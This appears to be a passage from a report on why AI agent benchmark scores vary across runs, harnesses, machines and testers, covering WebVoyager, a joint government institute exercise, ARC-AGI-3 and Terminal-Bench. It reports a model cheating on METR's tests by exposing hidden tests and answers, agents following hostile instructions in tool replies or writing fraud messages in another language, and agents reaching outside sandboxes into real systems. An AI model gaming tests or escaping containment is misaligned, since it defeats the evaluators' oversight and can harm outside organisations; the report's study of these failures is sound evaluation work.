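They also argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. Their results on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, show why this is too strict. With web search, GPT-5 answered 77 per cent correctly and GPT-4o answered 64 per cent, but GPT-5 was less predictable on individual questions, with an ICC of 0.50 against 0.74. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 50 questions, so random variation between attempts adds only about half a point of uncertainty to each average, too little to explain GPT-5's lead. The choice of only 50 questions adds more uncertainty than that.

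### The cost of repeated runs

The main objection to repeated runs is their cost. The 60,000 trajectories took 25.6 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, comparing two agents with 36 runs each would take more than 15 billion tokens, which Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for university groups. Cost also limits research on variation itself. Mustahsan and colleagues used only 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES to save money.

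The objection is often right for differences of one point, since few teams would gain enough from settling one to justify 36 runs. But a team that skips the runs shouldn't claim the difference. Larger differences need far fewer runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make software run faster, compared eight models in three rounds. Individual scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same models came first, second and last in every round.

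Each additional run also helps less than the one before. In *Business Arena* (2026), models run a simulated business, and the ICC measures the share of variation in final wealth that comes from differences between models. It was 0.89 when results were averaged over five runs and 0.94 when averaged over ten. These figures apply to a single simulated market, so extra runs can't show whether the models would rank the same in another one.

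Some tests are cheap enough to repeat many times. The full ContractBench evaluation of 38 models cost about 200 dollars. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. A typical combination's score varied more between identical runs than the six combinations' average scores differed from each other. In comparisons based on three runs, the weaker combination came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time, and a reliable comparison would have needed 39 to 113 runs of each combination. A run with one of their agents cost an estimated 8 cents, so 113 runs would cost about 9 dollars, but a run with another agent on the same model service cost 1.86 dollars.

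A limited budget goes further if the tester spends it on more tasks before more attempts. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

For a fixed total of nT attempts, the second term stays the same and the first falls as n rises. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 400 attempts spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68 per cent smaller than 400 attempts on 10 tasks. Adding tasks has this effect when the claim is about a kind of work in general. Once a tester has used every task in a benchmark, only more attempts will make the score on that benchmark more precise.

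Another way to save money is to repeat only the unstable test cases. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. These unstable cases are half the total, although the paper calls them a small set, so the saving would be limited. Another agent may be unstable on different cases.

### Do the findings hold for the strongest closed models?

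The 60,000-trajectory study includes no closed models (those not available for download). Smaller studies show that closed models' scores vary too, but don't establish by how much. The most direct of these is *EvoWeb* (2026), in which coding agents carry out ten successive requests on each of 32 web applications. Over three complete runs, the standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The 0.001 difference between the last two models' grades is therefore meaningless, but the gaps between groups of models were 0.05 or more.

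Fable 5 looks very stable, but a standard deviation calculated from only three runs can be several times too low by chance. More runs would be needed to show that Fable 5 really varies less than the other two.

Variation may also depend on the kind of task. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's results on scientific machine-learning problems varied only modestly when progress came from routine engineering. But on one problem, progress depended on a new way to state the training objective, which the model found in only two of four runs. An average over many tasks could hide this difference.

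Outsiders also can't find out why a closed model varies, because they don't control its hardware or which requests the provider processes together. But the limit from independent draws applies to any model. An agent that scores 95 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most 1.0 point, less than half the limit for DeepSWE. Even so, showing that another agent is one point better could take up to 15 runs of each.

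## Two re-tests by other teams: WebVoyager and the joint exercise of government institutes

Scores usually vary by a few points when one team repeats a test, but they can differ much more between teams. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* gives a success rate of 87.0 per cent on the WebVoyager benchmark for the model behind Operator, a web-browsing agent. The company Emergence AI measured 68.6 per cent when it tested Operator on its own revised version of WebVoyager. In 2025, a network of government AI institutes instead agreed on tasks and settings before anyone ran a test.

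### How a test on live websites goes out of date

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub, Google Flights and Booking.com. Live sites have complicated date pickers, pop-ups and cookie banners that copies such as WebArena's often lack, but testers can't reset a live site or stop it from changing. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people check every task independently and found 11 kinds of problem in how the tasks are worded and how teams run them.

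More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates. One asks for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, which no site can offer any more. Teams therefore change the dates. One team explained that it had added eight months, but many others don't say what they did. The new dates affect the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach them. Other tasks depend on the time of day, such as finding locksmiths that are "open now", or on the agent's location. ESPN, for example, may leave ice hockey off its home page in some countries.

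Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary also sometimes show agents a CAPTCHA or refuse them access. The Wilbur and Agent-E teams counted blocked attempts as failures, but most teams don't report how they handled them. *Surfer 2* reports a score of 97.1 per cent on WebVoyager, with its weakest results on the Cambridge Dictionary because of CAPTCHAs. Operator asks its user to deal with CAPTCHAs, so its score depends on whether the tester does so.

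Evaluators can also read the same instruction differently. If the task is to "book a highly-rated hotel", one evaluator may require a reservation and another only the name of a suitable hotel, and they may disagree about what counts as highly rated. Automatic scorers don't solve this problem, because they disagree with people on 20 to 40 per cent of WebVoyager attempts, according to earlier research cited by Akkil and colleagues.

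The table shows how much the procedures behind published WebVoyager scores differ. In each case the developers reported the score of their own agent.

| Agent | Tasks used | Who judged the attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | A program, then people checked every verdict | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Three people per task, by majority | 83.5% |
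| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | A program | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | A program, then people checked the failures | 89% |

The developers of Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them difficult but possible. The agent scored 89 per cent on the remaining 588 tasks, or about 523 successes. If it had failed all 55 removed tasks, its score on the full set would have been 81 per cent. Checking only the failures also favours the agent, as it did in the review of WebArena-Lite. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for instance by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

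### Rules for writing, running and judging the tasks

Akkil and colleagues' version has 535 tasks, 45 for search engines and 35 for each of the other 14 sites. They removed the roughly 15 per cent of original tasks that hardly require a web agent, such as finding the men's 100 metres world record, which a model may be able to give from its training. They then set rules for each stage of the test.

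- Writing: every task names the site to use, and an answer from another site counts as a failure. A program calculates the dates on the day of the test, for example 20 days ahead.
- Running: the authors recommend an internet address in the United States. A person may step in only for a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs. Testers may repeat an attempt after an outside problem, such as an outage, but not after an error or crash by the agent.
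- Judging: every task comes with written criteria for success. The tester saves a video, the final answer and the time taken, and people decide whether the agent succeeded.

The rule about sites changes what the test measures. In the WAREX experiments, the WebVoyager agent went to Google when a site failed. It could still pass a task this way under the old rules, but not under the new ones.

Annotators agreed on 95.9 per cent of verdicts. If two people had each passed 68.6 per cent of attempts at random, they would have agreed on 57 per cent, so the written criteria seem to work well. But the figure comes from a single project, so it doesn't show how often annotators at another laboratory would reach the same verdicts.

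### Operator's 87 and 68.6 per cent

Operator completed about 367 of the 535 tasks. Its success rate ranged from 100 per cent on Apple's site to 35 per cent on Booking.com, and its attempts took between 29 seconds and 23 minutes.

Sampling error and disagreement between annotators are too small to explain the gap of 18.4 points between the two scores. With 535 tasks, the sampling error is about four points either way. The annotators disagreed on about one task in 25, which could account for at most another four points.

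The change of tasks could explain much more. If 15 per cent of OpenAI's tasks were easy and Operator passed them all, it would have passed about 85 per cent of the rest. Akkil and colleagues say that about 10 per cent of their tasks require deeper reasoning, longer navigation or changing information. If these were all new and Operator failed every one, its score would fall from 87 to 76 per cent. Even this extreme case leaves about eight points unexplained. The rule about sites, stricter judging, blocked pages, the agent's location, and later changes to the websites or to Operator could each account for some of the remaining gap.

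Emergence AI measured only the total gap. It did not run Operator on the original tasks or apply its own criteria to OpenAI's recorded attempts, so it can't say how much each change contributed. The result therefore doesn't show that 87 per cent was wrong for the tasks and rules OpenAI used. Emergence AI also has an interest in the result because it makes Agent-E, a competing agent, though it has published its tasks and annotation software for others to check.

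Akkil and colleagues list OpenAI's scoring method and other details as unknown, but OpenAI published a supplement, *CUA eval extra information* (2025), which it says covers environments, prompts, sampling settings and scoring. According to the supplement, OpenAI ran WebVoyager in Operator's own browser because the model navigates by sight. For OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, OpenAI also moved the row of program icons from the left of the screen to the right because this improved performance. A second team that didn't know about such a change might get a lower score and not know why.

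Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, made a third measurement. It found success rates of 61.0 per cent for OpenAI's agent, 69.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you, click on buttons*. Google says that Browserbase gave all the models the same tasks on the same day, so changes to the websites should not have favoured any one of them. But Browserbase was not a neutral tester, because it had helped Google DeepMind train and evaluate Gemini models, according to its own *Training & evaluating browser agents*.

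The 61.0 per cent may also describe a different product. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* says its scores are for the models as offered to software developers unless it states otherwise. On another web benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, it gives 61.3 per cent for Operator, from the official leaderboard, and 44.3 per cent for OpenAI's model as tested by Browserbase. The scores of 87, 68.6 and 61 per cent for OpenAI's agent on WebVoyager come from three different tests and possibly two products.

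### Who did what in the joint exercise

The government institutes belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025, the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the network's third joint exercise and its first on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Nine members took part: the European Commission and the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and the models' scores were secondary.

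Singapore led the part of the joint exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This part had 156 tasks, mostly adapted from public benchmarks such as AgentDojo, and Kenya contributed ten new ones on fraud. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a tool's reply contained a hostile instruction, or the request was too vague to carry out safely without asking the user a question. All the tools were simulated. The institutes translated the tasks and tools from English into eight languages. Singapore then ran two models as agents, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller one that anyone can download (Model B). Two other models and people at the institutes judged the trajectories.

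The UK led the cybersecurity part. With the EU's AI Office and Australia, it tested two downloadable models, E and F, on hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). The three agreed on a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools for running commands. Each institute then varied different settings, usually one at a time.

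The exercise provides less evidence about reproducibility than the list of participants suggests. Only Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, once for each model and language. Three institutes ran the cybersecurity tests to make sure their set-ups matched, but Seah and colleagues report the results by model, not by institute, so readers can't see how closely the three agreed.

### What changed when the institutes changed a setting

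| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Attempts per task | From one to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on reasoning | No significant effect overall |
| Tools | Removed Python or command-line tool | Slightly lower scores; up to 120 times as many tokens |

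The report contradicts itself on temperature. Its detailed results show that Model E got worse as the temperature rose, but its key findings attribute the decline to Model F. The network's summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, also names Model F. The detailed results are more convincing because they include measurements. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39 per cent in relative terms, while the number of different commands it tried more than doubled.

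Temperature may not be the only reason the models differed. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens at each step, which may have kept it from picking unlikely ones at high temperatures. Model E had no such limit. Laboratories therefore need to publish more than the temperature for others to repeat the test. In a separate experiment on fraud and leaks, Korea varied Model A's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect.

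The results on token limits show why a tester should look at trajectories before raising a limit. Model E reached the limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model often repeated itself. The institutes estimated the effect of lower limits without new runs by counting only the successes that had used fewer tokens than each limit. The gains levelled off before one million tokens, though UK AISI warns that stronger models may make better use of more tokens. A step limit also caused problems in the fraud and leak tests, where some of Model B's attempts stopped with an error after 25 steps and annotators often couldn't classify them as safe or unsafe.

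On 49 per cent of the Intercode tasks, Model E succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Model F did so on 57 per cent.

### Translated tasks

A translated task can produce a different result because the model is less cautious in that language, the model is less capable in it, or the translation broke a tool. In Telugu, both agents wrote a fraudulent message from a telephone company that they had refused to write in English, which is evidence of weaker safeguards. But in other Telugu tasks, the agents converted names back into English letters, so the tools could not find them in the records, which were in Telugu script.

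Lower ability can also make an agent look safer. On tasks about leaks, Model B passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thinks this happened because the model was worse at following hostile instructions in Farsi, not because it was more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

The Korean team compared verdicts on the same tasks in English and Korean. In 50 cases the agent passed in English and failed in Korean, and the reverse happened in only nine. Such an uneven split would almost never occur by chance, but the comparison doesn't show whether the models, the translations or the annotators caused it.

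### Model judges and human readers

The two judge models disagreed with human annotators on about 23 and 28 per cent of trajectories, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, annotators often recorded a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges recorded a pass.

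An average can hide much larger errors. Japan's results for one judge on English tasks include two groups of 25.

| Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, hostile instruction in a tool's reply | 84% | 28% |
| Model B, harmless but risky request | 28% | 72% |

Across both groups, people passed 56 per cent and the judge passed 50 per cent, so a laboratory that checked only the totals would think the judge was fairly accurate.

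Human annotators also disagreed with each other. Singapore ran Model B's 25 harmless English tasks only once, yet Japan reports a pass rate of 28 per cent and Australia 12 per cent, a difference of four tasks. Seah and colleagues say that in unclear cases some annotators chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked the attempt as impossible to judge. They recommend agreeing on criteria for ambiguous tasks before the test.

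### Failures caused by the test

The institutes also read trajectories to find out why agents had failed. The instructions for one Intercode task gave the name of a file the agent needed as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both agents failed all ten times. A trajectory showed an agent trying to download a file that its sandbox couldn't reach, although the institutes could open it in an ordinary browser.

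To see how common such problems were, they searched the trajectories for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". These appeared in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The environment didn't necessarily cause each failure, since an agent's own slow program can also time out. Seah and colleagues add that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. But a language model that scanned the Intercode trajectories found problems with internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and very few of the easy ones. Some tasks may therefore have been hard partly because the sandbox had no internet connection.

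The simulated tools also caused failures. A GitHub search tool didn't accept a common way of searching by user, so agents that knew the real site made calls that failed. These failures would look like the agents' mistakes to someone who saw only the score.

### What an outside tester needs

Akkil and colleagues could measure a gap but not explain it, whereas the institutes could trace a failure to a wrong file name because they had the trajectories and the task files. For another team to explain a gap on WebVoyager, a developer would have to publish:

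- the exact wording of every task, with a list of changes and removals;
- the version of the agent, its prompts and all sampling settings and limits;
- the date and country of the test, and the rules for CAPTCHAs, retries and human help;
- the scoring instructions, and the trajectory and verdict for every attempt.

With this material, Akkil and colleagues could first have judged OpenAI's trajectories by their own criteria to measure the effect of the scoring. They could then have run Operator on OpenAI's tasks to see how much had changed since the first test, and finally on their new tasks. Both runs would also have required access to the same version of Operator, which only OpenAI could provide.

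Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that independent evaluators need to be able to run and repeat tests, publish without undue influence and continue their work over time. The joint exercise didn't give every participant these conditions. Kenya wrote tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran any models, and they could not tell whether the two countries had chosen this role. The report on the exercise doesn't name the models, so people outside the network can't repeat the tests exactly.

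Developers have reasons to withhold some of this material. They can justify keeping new tasks secret to avoid contamination, which happens when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. But WebVoyager's tasks are already public, so contamination does not justify hiding which ones a developer removed. Security is a better reason, and it applies to trajectories that contain a working cyberattack. Records of an agent looking for a hotel carry much less risk, provided the developer removes any personal data.

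Developers mainly want to keep their prompts and scaffold secret, because competitors could copy them. They can let an outside team run the agent without seeing its code, or share the details with that team in confidence. The public then has to trust the outside team, but no longer has to rely only on the developer's account of its own test. OSWorld's verified leaderboard already works in a similar way.

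## One model, several scores: harness, machine and scoring rule

When Emergence AI re-tested Operator, it changed the tasks, the rules and the judging together, so it could not tell how much each had lowered the score. The effect of one choice is easier to measure if a single tester varies it while keeping the model and the tasks the same. In 2026, ARC Prize varied the agent's memory in this way, Anthropic varied the limits on the agent's computer, and METR varied the rule for counting cheating.

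### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, turn-based puzzle games on a grid. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people needed, so an agent that solves a game by trying everything scores poorly.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best scores on the same set of games as 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize counts the scaffold as part of the harness, and these two harnesses differ in what the scaffold lets the model remember.

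OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official Standard harness, which discards the model's private reasoning after each action. The model still sees its past moves and any notes it chose to write, but once this record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages. If the model has worked out what a button does but hasn't written it down, it may have to work it out again on the next turn. Astra coped partly by writing very dense notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state.

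The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's service. One carries the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The other, compaction, replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model doesn't lose early discoveries.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
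| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, max and high. At the same setting, the adapter added between 36 points (at max) and 81 points (at low). With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Runs with the adapter cost less at every setting and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved at a given setting.

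### Like for like, or as people use it

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to use for comparing models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface.

OpenAI had argued for the other kind of test in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and it keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and in its programming agent, Codex. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games. It therefore recommends comparing models under the settings its customers use.

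The same interface can handicap some models more than others, since a model trained to rely on its private reasoning loses more from the Standard harness than one trained to write everything down. ARC Prize's treatment of a third harness, PRO-LONG, also gives some support to OpenAI's view. Astra could run its own code in PRO-LONG, and for a maze game with guards it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter. But those people could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, which the Standard harness doesn't allow a model to do.

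The case for the Standard harness is stronger when the goal is to compare companies' models. If each company supplies its own memory features, the scores compare whole products, and a weaker model with better memory software could score higher. An outside laboratory also can't inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's service carries from one turn to the next, so it can't find out why an attempt succeeded. But the adapter score is more useful to someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's service with both features on.

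Neither argument justifies comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9 per cent. News coverage then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web made the same comparison, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still an eightfold increase.

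### How the machine changes a coding score

In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands to do tasks such as building a program or fitting a statistical model. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The agent runs its programs inside the container, so the container's memory and processor capacity affect what the agent can do.

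Anthropic investigated why its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. It found that up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the benchmark's recommended resources (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026).

Software that runs containers has one setting for the amount of memory it guarantees and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even briefly exceeding it could end an attempt. The leaderboard used a different provider, which let containers briefly exceed that amount. Both testers could truthfully have said that they followed the recommended specification.

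Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows three of the six settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
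| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would leave more than 2 points of the gain, which came from agents solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

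In the task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages for data analysis. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favors methods that use little memory, and two models with the same knowledge of statistics could get different results because of the approach each usually takes.

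Anthropic changed memory and processor capacity together, so the 6 points can't be divided between them, although its examples all concern memory. The effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it did not test other companies' models rigorously. It also varied memory alone on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need less memory.

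Scores may also vary with the time of day. Anthropic has noticed this but hasn't measured it. Perhaps the model responds more slowly when many customers are using it. A company can avoid this by reserving hardware for its own tests, but outside testers usually can't.

Anthropic recommends publishing both container settings and choosing an upper limit that prevents accidental crashes without raising the score. Until testers do this, it advises scepticism about score differences of less than 3 points. Terminal-Bench adopted the method for version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity, chose limits that don't affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours. These changes reduced errors and timeouts, but a test with such limits shows less about whether an agent works efficiently.

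### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports how long a task a model can manage. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, at which that chance is one half, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the model passes nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to locate h precisely, and a few changed verdicts can move it a long way.

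In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

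| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The counting rule applies after the agent has finished, so METR could calculate all three figures from the same data. None of the difference comes from the harness, the machine or chance variation between runs.

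Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work, but the resulting 11.3 hours is too low if the model could have honestly solved tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success can make the estimate too high, since finding the answer to a week-long task in a hidden file may take only minutes. This rule gives over 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If the model found answers this way, that figure partly reflects how well METR had hidden them.

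Leaving out the cheating attempts can bias the score, because the tasks on which the model cheated aren't a random sample. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks will make it look too capable. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

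METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard rule gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't include the uncertainty about which rule to use. All three figures depend on how much cheating METR detected, because an undetected exploit counts as an ordinary success under every rule. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a laboratory without that access might miss some of the cheating and get a longer time horizon from the standard rule. METR also says that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

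METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion is not an independent check on OpenAI's scores. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Where testers nearly agree

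Different testers can also get similar scores. The table gives five results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. The leaderboard scores come from Terminal-Bench and the others from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026).

| Source of the score | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated | 88.0% |
| Public leaderboard | Codex CLI, made by OpenAI | 83.4% |
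| Anthropic's own run | mini-SWE-agent | About 83% |
| Harbor's reproduction | mini-SWE-agent | About 81% |
| Public leaderboard | Terminus 2, made by Terminal-Bench | 78.2% |

The two results with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, differ by about 2 points, or two tasks. Ordinary variation between runs could explain that, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found larger gaps between runs of the same setup, even on a larger benchmark. Anthropic reported the higher of the two scores, although it has a commercial reason to report a low one for a competitor. The full range in the table is nearly 10 points.

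Even with a shared scaffold, a score reported under one model's name may include another model's work. Anthropic reports 84.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5 with mini-SWE-agent, but in 20.9 per cent of attempts Fable refused on safety grounds and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. A laboratory that counted the refusals as failures would get a lower score.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra three times on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and measured a score of 59.1 per cent. For a separate index of programming agents, it ran Astra in Codex and measured 56 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap may be due to chance, because the average of three runs on 66 tasks can have a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points if every attempt is independent.

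The same caution applies to the top of the table. By late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67.2 per cent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. That 2-point gap amounts to four attempts out of 198.

### What a common harness fixes

Many of these differences would disappear if every laboratory used the same harness. Several groups have built software to make this possible, and each standardizes a different part of the test.

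For web benchmarks, BrowserGym and its companion software, AgentLab, make it easier to tell when a website or library has changed, but the tester still has to reset the sites and choose the agent's prompts.

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs the tests itself. It puts many combinations of model and scaffold through one harness and publishes their costs and logs with the scores. This removes differences in how developers run the benchmark, but readers still have to judge how much of a score is due to the scaffold. The leaderboard also omits scaffolds that nobody has submitted.

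Inspect, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute, leaves more choices to the tester. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a "solver" (its term for the scaffold) and a scorer. The library can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, and it logs the settings and messages. A second laboratory with the test's code and log can see what the first one did. But two laboratories using Inspect can still choose different solvers, memory limits and rules for handling cheating. METR has released Hawk, a platform for running evaluations on a large scale, and reports that at least one government unit uses it.

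The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions, created the CUBE standard to make it easier to move benchmarks between harnesses. A developer packages a benchmark once for use in any harness that supports the standard, and a registry lists the packages. This removes the errors introduced when each laboratory adapts the benchmark for itself. However, the harnesses can still behave differently, and every laboratory that uses a package will also get any faulty reference answers in it.

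Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench, lets a tester request an exact version of the benchmark with one command. Testers can also tell from the version number whether they can keep old results. If the first digit changes, they must run the agents again, because the tasks or resources have changed. If the second digit changes, they need only re-score the old attempts. Version 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated scoring programs. If only the third digit changes, the old scores remain valid.

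Testers who use Harbor still have to decide how to configure the model. Terminal-Bench's developers saw Claude Sonnet 5 hit its output limit and did not turn on a setting that allows longer outputs, though they say it might have helped. Artificial Analysis describes its conditions as identical for all models, but it uses the developer's recommended temperature if there is one and lets each reasoning model produce up to its own maximum output. These choices are reasonable, but another tester could reasonably make different ones.

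### Whether one harness is fair to every model

The main objection to a common harness is that it favours models trained to work with it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points more in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 scored 2.7 points more in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 when each used its own company's harness, and 2.2 points behind when both used Terminus 2. The leaderboard gives a margin of error of about 2 points on each score, so neither ranking is certain.

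A company's own scaffold doesn't always help, however. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored about 3 points lower in Codex than in Artificial Analysis's other setup.

The choice between the two scaffolds in the study of 60,000 coding attempts made a much larger difference. DeepSWE matched Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE was trained in, but scored only half as much as Devstral-2 in the simpler nano-agent. That training explains little of the change, because DeepSWE scored only 3 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, while Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points lower. Testing two models in the same harness can therefore hide a large difference between them, even if neither gains much from being familiar with it.

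Testing each model in both a common scaffold and its developer's own would reveal such cases but roughly double the cost. ARC Prize plans to do this and publish the Standard and Provider Adapter scores side by side, with the conditions labelled. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists the agent next to the model, and Epoch AI reports results for each combination of agent and model.

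## Test runs that reached real systems in 2026

Two laboratories can use the same harness and still run different tests if one laboratory's agent can reach something outside the sandbox. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their agents had reached outside the sandbox during cybersecurity tests and broken into real organisations' systems.

### What isolation should guarantee

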